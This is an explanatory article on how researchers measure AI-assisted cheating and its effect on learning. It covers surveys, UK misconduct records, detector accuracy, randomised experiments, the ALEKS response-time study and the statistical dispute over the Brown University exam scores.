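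Christensen Hughes and McCabe describe a survey that McCabe and Linda Trevino carried out in the 1990s at nine American universities that another researcher had surveyed in the early 1960s. The share of students who had cheated at all had grown only modestly, but the share who had copied from another student in a test had doubled from 26 to 52 per cent. McCabe and Trevino concluded that students who cheated were doing so more often and in more ways.

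The International Center for Academic Integrity reports that 65 to 75 per cent of McCabe's later students had cheated at least once, but only 19 or 20 per cent had done so at least five times. AI could therefore have turned many occasional cheats into regular ones without changing the share who had cheated at least once. The surveys by Challenge Success do ask about frequency, which makes a very large increase less likely, but they rely on students to remember and admit their cheating, and Pope has said that students, if anything, under-report how often they cheat. Dishonest acts also differ in how much of a student's work they replace, yet a student who copied two sentences in 2019 and one who submits a whole chatbot essay in 2026 each count as one person who cheated. By contrast, FutureEd describes a maths platform whose logs show high-school students spending 31 per cent less time on problems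 they can paste into a chatbot.

Students' ideas of what counts as cheating may also be changing. In 2024–25, according to Phi Delta Kappan, 49 per cent of students in the Challenge Success survey used AI to generate ideas for schoolwork and 40 per cent used it to revise or improve an assignment. Some teachers allow this and others forbid it. Michael Robb of the charity Common Sense Media told Education Week (2026) that teachers and students both struggle to tell where acceptable use ends. If students come to see a forbidden use as normal, they may stop reporting it as "unauthorised" while doing it more. Treating all AI use as cheating, however, would overstate how much students cheat. 雷科技 reports that 94 per cent of students in a March 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, had used generative AI in assessed work, but that figure includes uses their universities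 permit.

Some students who cheat also lie about it in surveys. This does not hide a trend if the same share of cheats lie each year. If half of them confess in both years, for example, a doubling of cheating still appears as a doubling. But the trend is distorted if students are less willing to admit using a chatbot than copying from a friend, or if warnings about AI make them more nervous about confessing to anything.

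Researchers can reduce this problem with a method called randomised response. Each student secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but the researchers can still estimate the total. If p is the true share of cheats, the expected share of "yes" answers is

0.5 + 0.5p

If 65 per cent answer "yes", then p is 30 per cent. The coin adds so much random noise that researchers in this example need roughly four times as many students to match the precision of a direct question.

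Newton and Essex cite studies in which this method produced higher estimates of cheating than direct questions did. They also cite an experiment in which students given an incentive to tell the truth reported substantially more contract cheating (getting someone else to do the work). None of the studies in their own review used either technique, so their figures of 29.9 and 54.7 per cent are probably too low. Direct questions about chatbots may also produce estimates that are too low, even in anonymous surveys, because students have to trust the promise of anonymity.

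### Proven cases at UK universities

University disciplinary records only include students who were caught, but they don't depend on students confessing to a researcher. For The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025), reporters asked 155 UK universities for their figures, and 131 supplied at least some. Proven cases of cheating with AI rose from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24, while plagiarism cases fell from 19 to 15.2. The Guardian projected about 7.5 AI cases and 8.5 plagiarism cases per 1,000 for 2024–25, based on figures up to May 2025.

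If the figure of 19 is also from 2022–23, the two kinds of case together barely changed at first, going from 20.6 to 20.3 per 1,000. That would be consistent with displacement if universities could prove both equally well, but AI use is harder to prove. Software can match a plagiarised passage to its source, while a chatbot's essay has no source to match. Peter Scarfe, a psychologist at the University of Reading, told the Guardian that AI use is "near impossible to prove". He and his colleagues had submitted AI-written work to their own university's assessments, and 94 per cent of it went undetected.

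The table below shows how much this matters. The first three rows use the Guardian's figures, and the last two estimate the real number of cases using invented percentages for the share that are proven.

| Cases per 1,000 students | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven AI cases | 1.6 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Proven plagiarism | 19 | 15.2 | 8.5 |
| Both | 20.6 | 20.3 | 16 |
| Real cases, if universities prove 20% of each kind | 103 | 101.5 | 80 |
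| Real cases, if they prove 20% of plagiarism and 5% of AI use | 127 | 178 | 192.5 |

The same records are consistent with a 22 per cent fall in cheating or a 52 per cent rise. Over the two years, proven plagiarism falls by 10.5 and proven AI use rises by 5.9. Assuming the rates of proof stay constant, total cheating has risen if a case of AI use is less than about 56 per cent as likely to be proven as a case of plagiarism (5.9 ÷ 10.5). Scarfe's experience suggests the ratio could easily be lower, in which case AI has increased cheating as well as displacing some of it. But nobody has measured the ratio, and universities have always missed most cheating. Times Higher Education's *One in six UK students admits cheating in online exams* (2022) reports that in a 2022 poll of 900 UK undergraduates, staff had caught only 5 per cent of those who admitted cheating.

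The rates of proof have probably not stayed constant either. Staff who had barely heard of ChatGPT in early 2023 were looking for it a year later, so some of the rise in AI cases must come from increased detection. Changes in labelling can produce the same pattern. More than 27 per cent of the universities that replied still had no separate category for AI misuse in 2023–24. When a university creates one, it counts as AI misuse some cases it would once have filed as plagiarism, although no student has behaved differently. Some of the missing plagiarism may also be going undetected, because matching software finds nothing when a student copies an article and has a chatbot reword it.

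### Why AI detectors don't solve the problem

A reliable detector would make the records far more useful, since universities could run it on essays from before and after ChatGPT. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, review tests of existing detectors. In 2023, one group tested 14 and found that all were less than 80 per cent accurate overall. The detectors missed about a fifth of AI-written passages, and about half once someone had edited or paraphrased the text. Another group ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3 per cent of these essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

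Newer detectors are better. In a 2026 test of four detectors on 160 documents, false accusations were rare and one detector did well even on disguised AI text. The researchers still advised universities not to rely on a detector alone in high-stakes cases. Josh Fleming, director of strategy at England's university regulator, said in November 2026 that such software was not reliable enough for disciplinary cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

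Strong evidence about a whole class may not prove anything about one student. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, set a take-home exam on which 86 students averaged 96 out of 100. He then gave a supervised final exam, on which the 59 students who finished the course averaged about 49. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Topaz and Bahl found almost no correlation between students' marks in the two exams (0.06), which is hard to explain by nerves or a harder paper alone. But a final that tested quite different skills could have had the same effect, and the marks can't identify who cheated. If 50 students in a class like this cheated, official records might still include none of them.

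Later counts will be hard to compare with the Guardian's because universities are changing how they look for cheating. Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts with the plagiarism checker Turnitin, according to Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount* (2026). If they check less work for copying as a result, their plagiarism figures could fall without any drop in copying. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which draws on the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities, finds that they increasingly rely on students' declarations, oral questioning and admissions. Under such procedures, the number of proven cases depends partly on how many students confess.

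## Controlled experiments on learning with AI

Students who hand in a chatbot's work may never learn what the assignment was meant to teach. Researchers can look for this harm without relying on confessions or disciplinary records by randomly choosing which students may use AI and then testing all of them without it.

### What random assignment identifies

When researchers randomly assign which students get AI, the groups don't differ on average in ability or anything else that affects marks. If the groups are large enough, researchers can use the marks of students without AI to estimate how the others would have done without it, so they don't need a baseline from before 2022.

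A controlled experiment measures how access to one tool affects particular students doing a particular task under particular rules. Where the effect of AI depends on an institution's checks, a result from one institution can be wrong for another.

Both groups also live in a world with AI, so comparing them can't detect harms they share, such as any loss of employers' trust in their grades.

### A chatbot that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores

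The best-known experiment took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in grades 9 to 11. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two tools built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model and now several generations old. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor included material from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, guided pupils with hints instead of giving them answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

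Teachers first reviewed a topic with the whole class, according to The Hechinger Report. Each class then practised the same problems in one of the three ways, chosen at random, and took a test on the topic without AI. The researchers repeated this for four topics, with 90 minutes of practice each time.

| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
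| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative changes. If pupils without AI had scored 30 out of 100 on both the practice and the exam, those with GPT Base would have scored about 44 on the practice and 25 on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor would have scored 68 on the practice and about 30 on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the plain chatbot as a crutch. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that it was helping. GPT Tutor removed most of the loss, but pupils who did far better in practice with it showed no clear gain in the exam. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found a similar split between homework and exam marks in a much larger study of Chinese pupils, though without random assignment.

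The 17 per cent figure may not apply to newer models. A model that makes fewer mistakes can explain a problem better, but it also gives pupils less reason to check its answers or work anything out for themselves.

### Learning gains at Middlebury College

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment at Middlebury College, in the United States, that had the opposite result. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open on their computers, running GPT-4o, also an old model now. The rest could use only sources such as Google and Wikipedia. All then took a short test without AI, and came back about a week later for another test and essay, also without it.

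On the first test, students without AI answered 56.3 per cent of the questions correctly, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. A week later it still added 5.1 points to an average of 49.5 per cent. Each gain equals 0.27 standard deviations, which is large for education research, where the median effect across 747 trials was 0.10. Only about two-thirds of students allowed to use AI did so. Dividing 0.27 by 0.67 gives an estimated effect on the first test of about 0.40 standard deviations for those who used AI because they were allowed to.

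AI access barely improved the first essays. Students who had been allowed AI for those essays wrote clearer and more relevant ones a week later, although the estimated gain in overall quality was too imprecise to be sure of.

Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs. About half of the ChatGPT users mainly asked it for explanations, while a third had it do the work. The first essays of students who had it do the work were 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's, but the advantage had vanished a week later. These students' test scores held up less well than those of students who asked for explanations, but the estimates are too rough to establish a difference. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning.

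The experiment also estimated cheating against a control group, which surveys and disciplinary records can't do. On the first test, 4.9 per cent of students in the control group broke the rules, according to supervisors or their own later admissions. Access to AI during the study period raised this by 12.6 percentage points, to about 17.5 per cent, even though two supervisors were watching each room. This is an amplified harm, though the increase could be quite different in a graded course, since these students had little at stake beyond lottery tickets for a cash prize. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain on the first test.

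Study time may partly explain why the results differed from those in Turkey. Students at Middlebury had little else to do during the session, and those with AI studied for as long as those without it. In an ordinary week, the students with AI could have finished early. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against concluding that widespread use of AI will increase learning overall. If a chatbot helped students learn 20 per cent more per hour but they studied for half as long, they would learn 40 per cent less.

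### Evidence from other experiments

The time students save by using AI does seem to affect how much they learn. In a 2025 experiment by Barcaui, Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it spent 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

That experiment appears in Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review published in November by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. Their database held 1,686 papers on AI and education, and they judged that only 52 provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of those 52 used random assignment. The database also includes descriptive studies and reviews, so not all of the other papers were trying to establish cause and effect. A language model did much of the first screening for the latest update and may have rejected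 some good studies.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they have it do their work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. On the same scale, the plain chatbot in Turkey caused a loss of 0.19. Both results can be true because the experiments tested different tools in different settings, and many of the tools were designed to teach.

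It is also unclear which features of a tool prevent harm. In a 2026 experiment by Cao and colleagues, which the Stanford review includes, American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer with an explanation than from one that began with encouragement and hints. This result weighs against concluding from GPT Tutor's success that chatbots should withhold answers.

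Many of these experiments lasted only a few hours. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports one that ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned pupils used the learning platform Khan Academy in their remedial maths sessions, along with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set up to coach them instead of giving answers. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year. Pupils gain about as much from practising on Khan Academy without the tutor, so the tutor may have added little. Because the experiment tested the platform and the tutor together, it can't show how much each contributed.

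### When a harm depends on the design of the tool

If changing an AI tool, or the teaching around it, removes a harm, the harm depended on an interaction between the AI and whatever was changed. In an experiment in Turkey, two groups of pupils practised with GPT-4, but only the group with the plain version did worse in the exam, so access to GPT-4 was not enough to cause the loss.

But this experiment had only three groups, and measuring an interaction requires a fourth that received the teachers' hints on paper, without AI. Suppose we scale the scores so that the average without AI or hints is 100, which puts the plain chatbot's pupils at 83 and the tutor's pupils at about 100. If paper hints alone would also have left the average at 100, then AI lowered scores by 17 points without hints and not at all with them, and the whole loss is an interaction. If paper hints would have raised the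 average to 117, then AI lowered scores by 17 points with or without hints. The interaction would be zero, and the hints in GPT Tutor would only have offset the loss from AI.

A few paper hints would probably not raise exam scores by 17 per cent, so most of the loss is likely to be an interaction. In an experiment with 344 pupils in England, also in the Stanford review, pupils who studied a text only with a chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes, with or without the chatbot. This experiment too lacked a comparison group, one with neither the chatbot nor notes, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from using AI and how much from not taking notes.

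An interaction of this kind does not automatically make the school responsible. The result in Turkey depended on the chatbot's design, which an AI company normally decides. A school can choose a safer tool for its lessons, but it can't stop pupils from opening an ordinary chatbot at home.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, did include all four groups. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee spent a lesson on a maths practice platform. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI tutor. Independently, they made half of them follow a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. Such a design is called factorial, because it tests every combination of two or more factors. The researchers analysed it with the equation

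score = α + β₁ × AI + β₂ × rule + β₃ × (AI × rule)

where "AI" and "rule" are each 1 for pupils who had them and 0 for those who did not. α is the average score with neither, β₁ is the effect of AI without the rule, β₂ is the effect of the rule without AI, and β₃ is the interaction.

A week later, pupils answered two questions on what they had practised. AI alone and the rule alone made almost no difference, but combining them added 0.085 correct answers beyond their separate effects, or about 4 percentage points per question. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the rule gave pupils a reason to learn from the tutor, because copying one answer would not get them through the next question. The evidence is weak, however, because when the researchers subtracted scores on a topic the pupils had not practised, the added gain fell to 0.04 and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

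Experiments can also keep the technology the same and change the institution. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) did this with Khan Academy in India, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. Protected practice time, supervision and other support in school raised weekly use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes and maths scores by almost half a standard deviation. They concluded that organisation, not technology, was the main constraint. But the experiment varied only the support, so it could not measure how much the technology contributed, and the pupils still needed something to practise on.

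### The experiment that would test supervision

The most useful factorial experiment for the dispute over coursework would vary both whether students can use AI and whether their assessment is supervised. Researchers would randomly assign students on a real course to one of the four combinations for a term. At the end, everyone would take the same supervised test, because marks for unsupervised work would partly measure the chatbot. The results might look like these invented ones.

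| Average mark on the final test | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised coursework | 70 | 68 |
| Unsupervised coursework | 66 | 50 |

Here AI lowers the average by 2 marks when coursework is supervised and by 16 when it is not. Without AI, lack of supervision lowers the average by 4 marks. If the separate effects added up, students with both AI and unsupervised coursework would average 64. They average 50, so the interaction accounts for 14 of the 20 marks they lose. If AI instead lowered the average by 16 marks in both rows, supervising coursework would not protect learning from AI, although it might still stop students from getting credit for a chatbot's work.

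Nobody appears to have run this experiment. None of the 52 studies, as Walker and colleagues describe them, randomly assigned students to both AI access and a form of assessment. One difficulty is that students in the unsupervised group without AI might use it secretly, which would shrink the measured effect of AI on unsupervised work and so the estimated interaction. The experiment would also need to be large, because estimating an interaction takes about four times as many students as estimating an equally large average effect of AI with the same precision.

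Students may also refuse to accept it. For *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, Benedek and Sziklai (2025) randomly divided about 95 students on a mathematical course at Corvinus University of Budapest into two groups in spring 2025. One group could use AI in class and in graded exams, while the other had to take its exams on offline computers. Everyone would also take a short true-or-false test on paper. The design covered only two of the four combinations of learning and taking exams with or without AI, because the same group could use AI for both.

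To make the grading fair, the lecturers raised the marks of whichever group did worse until the averages matched. Students objected that those with AI could get the same marks with far less work, and some students depended on their grades for scholarships. They complained to the press and to a government minister's office, although the university's ethics board and student council had approved the experiment. A week before the exam period, the university decided to let everyone use AI in the final exam.

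In the second midterm exam, students with AI averaged 11.5 points out of 18 and those without it averaged 5.9. On the paper test, the AI group averaged 30.1 out of 50 and the offline group 27.7, although Benedek and Sziklai had expected the offline group to do better. The offline students had just learned that they would have AI in the final and may have stopped revising, so the comparison no longer shows the effect of either way of learning.

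Both averages were poor, since guessing alone would earn 25. If students guessed every answer they didn't know and got half of those right, the AI group knew about 10 of the 50 answers and the offline group about 5. Benedek and Sziklai conclude that uncontrolled AI use had reduced students' knowledge by 20 to 40 percentage points compared with earlier years. Random assignment does not support that conclusion, because the earlier students took different exams. The paper test was also worth only 10 of the course's 100 points, so students had little reason to prepare for it.

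Benedek and Sziklai suggest that future researchers could warn students before they enrol, or have the two groups swap halfway through the term. Swapping would treat students more equally, but anyone who learned little in the half with AI would start the half without it already behind.

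## Student work before and after ChatGPT

Most experiments on AI and learning give students one tool for a short time. To see what students do when they choose for themselves, researchers have used records that began well before November 2022. Some of the most detailed come from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million users a year. It sets problems, records the answers and how long they took, and picks the next problem to suit the student.

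*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.2 million of these interactions from summer 2015 to summer 2025. The students ranged from fifth graders, about 10 years old, to undergraduates taking College Algebra.

### Comparing word problems with graph problems

Nearly all these students got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so Rismanchian and colleagues compared two kinds of problem instead of two groups of students. A word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot or draw one with ALEKS's tools, so the student has much less to paste.

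This is a form of difference-in-differences, with problems in place of people or towns. The times below are invented.

| Typical seconds per problem | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 200 | 144 | 0.72 |
| Graph problems | 300 | 270 | 0.90 |

Students now spend 28 per cent less time on word problems, 144 seconds instead of 200. Copying problems into a chatbot can't explain all of that drop, because students also spend 10 per cent less time on graph problems, which are harder to copy. Perhaps the website has become faster. If time on word problems had also fallen by only 10 per cent, it would be 180 seconds. The actual time is 20 per cent below that, which is the estimated effect of word problems being easy to copy into a chatbot. The estimate assumes that without ChatGPT both times would have changed in the same proportion, which researchers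 call the assumption of parallel trends.

Rismanchian and colleagues did the same calculation for hundreds of topics over ten years with this equation:

Y(j, q) = δ(j) + τ(q) + β × AISusceptible(j) × TimeAfter(q) + u(j, q)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y(j, q) | The average logarithm of the time students spent on topic j in quarter q |
| δ(j) | The usual level for topic j, since some topics always take longer |
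| τ(q) | Anything that affects all topics in quarter q, such as the season or a change to the website |
| AISusceptible(j) | 1 for word problems, 0 for graph problems |
| TimeAfter(q) | 0 before ChatGPT, then 1, 2, 3 and so on for each later quarter |
| β | The extra change per quarter in word problems |
| u(j, q) | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained |

β is the quarterly change in the logarithm of time spent, so it can be read as an approximate percentage change. For college students it was −0.0284, or about 2.8 per cent less time each quarter. Over 11 quarters this compounds to a fall of about 27 per cent, since e^(11 × −0.0284) = 0.73.

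### Time spent on each problem

| Group or test | Time on word problems relative to graph problems, after 11 quarters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| College students, practising | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |
| High-school students, practising | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| Middle-school students, practising | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| Grade 5 pupils, practising | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| College placement test, unproctored | −11.6% | −16.3% to −6.5% |
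| College placement test, proctored | 0.0% | −3.0% to +3.1% |

The time students spent on graph problems stayed about the same. The Grade 5 result is too small to distinguish from zero, which makes sense if young children work near an adult more often and have less access to chatbots.

Before ChatGPT, students in the high-school and college courses had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. Adjusting for this trend increased the estimated falls to 37.0 per cent in high school and 35.8 per cent in college. But the trend looked partly cyclical, so it might not have continued.

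The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the change. The figures in the table are the end points of a straight line fitted to the period after ChatGPT's release. If the equation instead assumes a single drop that stays the same size, the falls are 13.9 per cent in high school and 10.0 per cent in college. The evidence that students sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one estimate of how much they did.

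More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to decide which maths course a new student can take, and only some sittings are proctored, or supervised. In 12.2 million response times from these tests, students sped up on word problems after chatbots arrived, but only in unproctored sittings. If chatbots had taught them to solve word problems more efficiently, they should have been faster in proctored sittings too. The fall in test times was therefore an interaction between the arrival of chatbots and the absence of a supervisor.

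### Answers in proctored tests

A student who finishes faster may still have learned the material. To check, the researchers looked at how well students answered word problems in proctored placement tests. New students usually take the test once without supervision, practise on ALEKS, and then take it again. The second score matters most for their placement.

ALEKS normally chooses test questions according to a student's earlier answers. If a chatbot had supplied some of those answers, the student might get harder questions and seem to have learned less. The researchers therefore used only questions that ALEKS had assigned at random, about one in 30. That left 6,698 answers to 66 different questions, all from proctored tests taken between mid-2020 and the end of 2025.

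Over the 11 quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a student who gets 80 per cent of questions right has odds of 4. Cutting those odds by 25 per cent gives 3, or 75 per cent correct. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.56 to 0.98, so that student's score could have fallen to anywhere between 69 per cent and just under 80 per cent.

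Some coverage made the loss look much bigger. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* says that correct answers fell from about 80 to about 60 per cent, and calls this a roughly 25 per cent reduction in the odds. But a fall from 80 to 60 per cent would cut the odds from 4 to 1.5, a reduction of 62.5 per cent. The paper's text doesn't report such a fall. The columnist may have taken a quarter off the percentage instead of the odds, or read the numbers from a chart of unadjusted yearly averages.

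In unproctored tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly rose by 85 per cent, enough to raise a student's chance of a correct answer from 80 to 88 per cent. A college that looked only at these scores would have concluded that its new students were getting better at word problems.

### Weaknesses of the study

The evidence on knowledge is much weaker than the evidence on time, because the sample is small and the interval only just excludes zero change. Rismanchian and colleagues also tested the result by randomly shuffling the word-problem labels among the questions 1,000 times. An effect at least as large as the observed one appeared in 5.6 per cent of these shuffles. When they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty, the figure was 2.7 per cent, which is the only one of the two that the main text reports.

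The researchers argue that no explanation except AI predicts lower scores with supervision and higher scores without it. That may be true of any single explanation, but two separate causes could together produce the same pattern. Students might have used chatbots during unproctored tests, raising those scores, while weaker reading skills after the pandemic lowered proctored scores on word problems but not on graphs. AI would then have inflated some scores without causing the loss of knowledge. The proctored answers show no such decline before ChatGPT, though they cover only ten quarters of that period, most of them during the pandemic. The loss that a plain chatbot caused in the Turkish experiment makes AI the more likely explanation here too.

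The data do not link any student's chatbot use to a failed question. ALEKS does not record what students do in other windows, and the practice times and placement tests come from different groups of students.

Newer AI also weakens the comparison, because many models can now read a screenshot of a graph and some can operate a web browser. This makes graph problems easier to do with AI than they were in 2023. If students had started using AI on graph problems too, the gap between the two kinds of problem would have shrunk and the study would understate the effect. The steady times on graph problems suggest that few students were doing this by summer 2025, but the method will probably work less well on later data.

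Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and Rismanchian has been an intern there. It isn't obvious which result the company would prefer. Evidence that students learn less from its homework is bad publicity, but the paper also recommends using more AI-resistant problems, which ALEKS already supplies. The researchers offer anonymised data on request, so an outside team could repeat the analysis.

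### What the results mean for homework

Unsupervised homework has always depended on students doing the work themselves. Before 2022, students could cheat on ALEKS by asking a friend or paying for answers on Chegg. But the time they spent on word problems was not falling relative to the time they spent on graph problems, so any harm from this cheating was not growing detectably in the logs. The lack of supervision was an old weakness, and AI appears to have amplified the harm from it since 2022.

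Proctoring an exam lets a college measure accurately what students know, but it does not replace the homework practice they missed. Although the students in the proctored tests could not easily use a chatbot, they still did worse on word problems, presumably because some had skipped the practice. The prospect of such an exam might persuade students to practise properly, but these students did worse even though the test decided their first maths course.

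Chatbot answers can also lead the platform to overestimate what a student knows. ALEKS treats a run of correct answers as mastery of a topic and moves on to material that builds on it. A student who pasted in the answers is then unprepared for the harder problems and has another reason to use a chatbot.

Rismanchian and colleagues doubt that universities could supervise all student work, and expect the cost to fall hardest on poorer ones. They prefer to redesign the problems, though they admit that a format that resists AI now may stop doing so by next year.

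### A take-home exam at Brown University

In Roberto Serrano's economics course at Brown University in spring 2026, the exam rules changed while access to chatbots stayed the same. Serrano had always held the midterm in person, but that spring he made it take-home out of concern for his students' mental health, according to Fortune (2026). A shooting on campus in December 2025 had killed two students, one of whom had asked him days earlier to be her adviser. His students scored much lower on the proctored final than on the take-home midterm.

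Students in Serrano's course had 11 hours to complete a closed-book exam designed to take two. About 30 people normally take the course, but 86 enrolled after Serrano announced the format. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) reports a median mark of 98 per cent and 40 perfect scores. Earlier midterms, which Serrano describes as easier, averaged between 65 and 80. Many students proved one result with the same roundabout argument, which ChatGPT also produced when Serrano gave it the question.

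He then announced that the final would be proctored, and that he would void the midterm if the two sets of marks did not roughly match. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more missed the final. About 22 of these 27 had perfect midterm scores. Among the 59 who finished, the average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final, and only one student improved.

In Svrluga's *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (2026), Serrano said it was "basically impossible" to explain the data without massive cheating. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cheating Scandal Uncovered at Brown University* (2026) states that the use of AI "directly caused harm", though this is an entry in a database of AI incidents and does not represent the organisation's official views.

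Even if Serrano is right about the cheating, his two exams cannot show how much of it AI caused. Students had chatbots throughout the term, and the exams differed in whether anyone was watching. To measure AI's effect, we would need results from a similar class that took a take-home exam before chatbots, but Serrano had never set one.

Older studies of other courses offer a rough substitute. Topaz and Bahl, who analysed the Brown scores, cite a 2020 study of two online courses in which marks were about 14 and 19 points lower with webcam supervision than in earlier terms without it. Another study, of roughly 2,000 students during the pandemic, found a correlation of 0.59 between proctored and unproctored marks. At Brown the gap was 47 points and the correlation was 0.06. The contrast suggests chatbots made unsupervised exams much less reliable, although the Brown class may also have attracted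 people who hoped to cheat.

### What the Brown scores can prove

Critics of Serrano's conclusion proposed innocent explanations for the drop. Students may have been more anxious in the exam hall, the final may have been harder, and near-perfect marks have little room to rise. Topaz and Bahl made generous allowances for such effects, with 20 points for the comfort of a take-home exam, 12 for a harder final and 6 for anxiety.

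Each of these would lower everyone's marks by a similar amount, so students who did best on the midterm should still have done relatively well on the final. In simulated classes built on these assumptions, the correlation between the two exams averaged 0.59, and the changes in students' marks varied only about half as much as in the real class.

Topaz and Bahl could not distinguish the real class's correlation of 0.06 between midterm and final marks from chance. They ran a permutation test, using a computer to shuffle the 59 final marks among the students at random 100,000 times and calculate the correlation with the midterm marks each time. Chance alone produced correlations between −0.25 and 0.26 in 95 per cent of the shuffles. With only 59 students, the test could easily miss a weak link. It would detect a correlation of about 0.16 only 23 per cent of the time, but it would detect one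 of about 0.41, near the bottom of the range expected under the innocent explanations, 93 per cent of the time.

Topaz and Bahl then made the innocent explanations as strong as they could by setting the drop to whatever size reproduced both class averages. Even then, the simulated classes matched the real one only when luck on the day accounted for more than half of the variation in marks.

They also fitted a mixture model, which treats the class as a blend of two kinds of result. In a linked pair of marks, both exams reflect what the same student knows. In an unlinked pair, the midterm mark carries no information about the final mark. The model gives each pair of marks the probability

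q × P(marks if unlinked) + (1 − q) × P(marks if linked)

and finds the value of q that best fits the whole class, which was 0.965. It would be easy to report this as proof that 96.5 per cent of the students cheated, but q does not count cheats. When Topaz and Bahl ran the model on simulated classes with no cheating, the average value of q ranged from 0.16 to 0.85, depending on how the honest students' marks arose. Models with no linked pairs at all also fitted the Brown scores about as well.

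The scores are not enough to determine why the midterm and final results were unrelated. In simulations of honest classes where the final tested skills unrelated to the midterm's, 22 per cent of classes had a correlation as close to zero as Brown's and score changes at least as spread out. Nobody has publicly said that Serrano's final covered different material, but the marks alone do not rule it out. They also cannot distinguish AI use from ordinary collusion, and some study partners had handed in essentially identical papers with identical mistakes. The roundabout proof that both students and ChatGPT produced is better evidence of AI use than any of the statistics.

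The scores cannot show which students cheated. An honest student who panicked in the exam hall might fall from 95 to 45, while one who cheated but knew the material might fall much less. The mixture model could calculate each student's probability of having cheated, but these probabilities have to average 0.965, so nearly every student would appear to have cheated.

Topaz and Bahl turned their analysis into an eight-step protocol for later disputes. Investigators first check the scores against other published records, quantify each innocent explanation, and work out what it predicts for students' pairs of marks. They then test the pairs without a model, and can stop there if the marks are strongly related. Otherwise, they make the assumptions most favorable to the innocent explanations, fit a model that allows for them, and test the whole method on simulated classes where they know the truth.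 Finally, they include what the evidence cannot show among their findings.

Brown's academic code committee insisted on proof against individual students, which the scores could not provide. Serrano voided the midterm for everyone and raised the weight of the final to 80 per cent. That remedy fits the evidence better, because the scores are much stronger evidence about the exam than about any one student.

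Clearer rules would probably not have prevented the problem, since a closed-book exam already forbids chatbots. Brown University was still considering whether it needed a baseline AI policy when its *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* was published in July 2026. Princeton has been moving away from take-home finals, and the number scheduled fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026.

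### Whether grades still mean anything

One class cannot show that marks for unsupervised work have lost their meaning everywhere. If they had, students' grades should have become harder to predict from tests they took before college. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses by how much of the work AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, the relationship between grades and scores on the SAT or ACT, the American admissions tests, did not detectably change in courses where AI could do more of the work.

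That is some evidence against a general collapse, but the university stopped requiring test scores in 2021, so the mix of students who submitted them may have changed. Students can also keep the same ranking by grades while all of them learn less.

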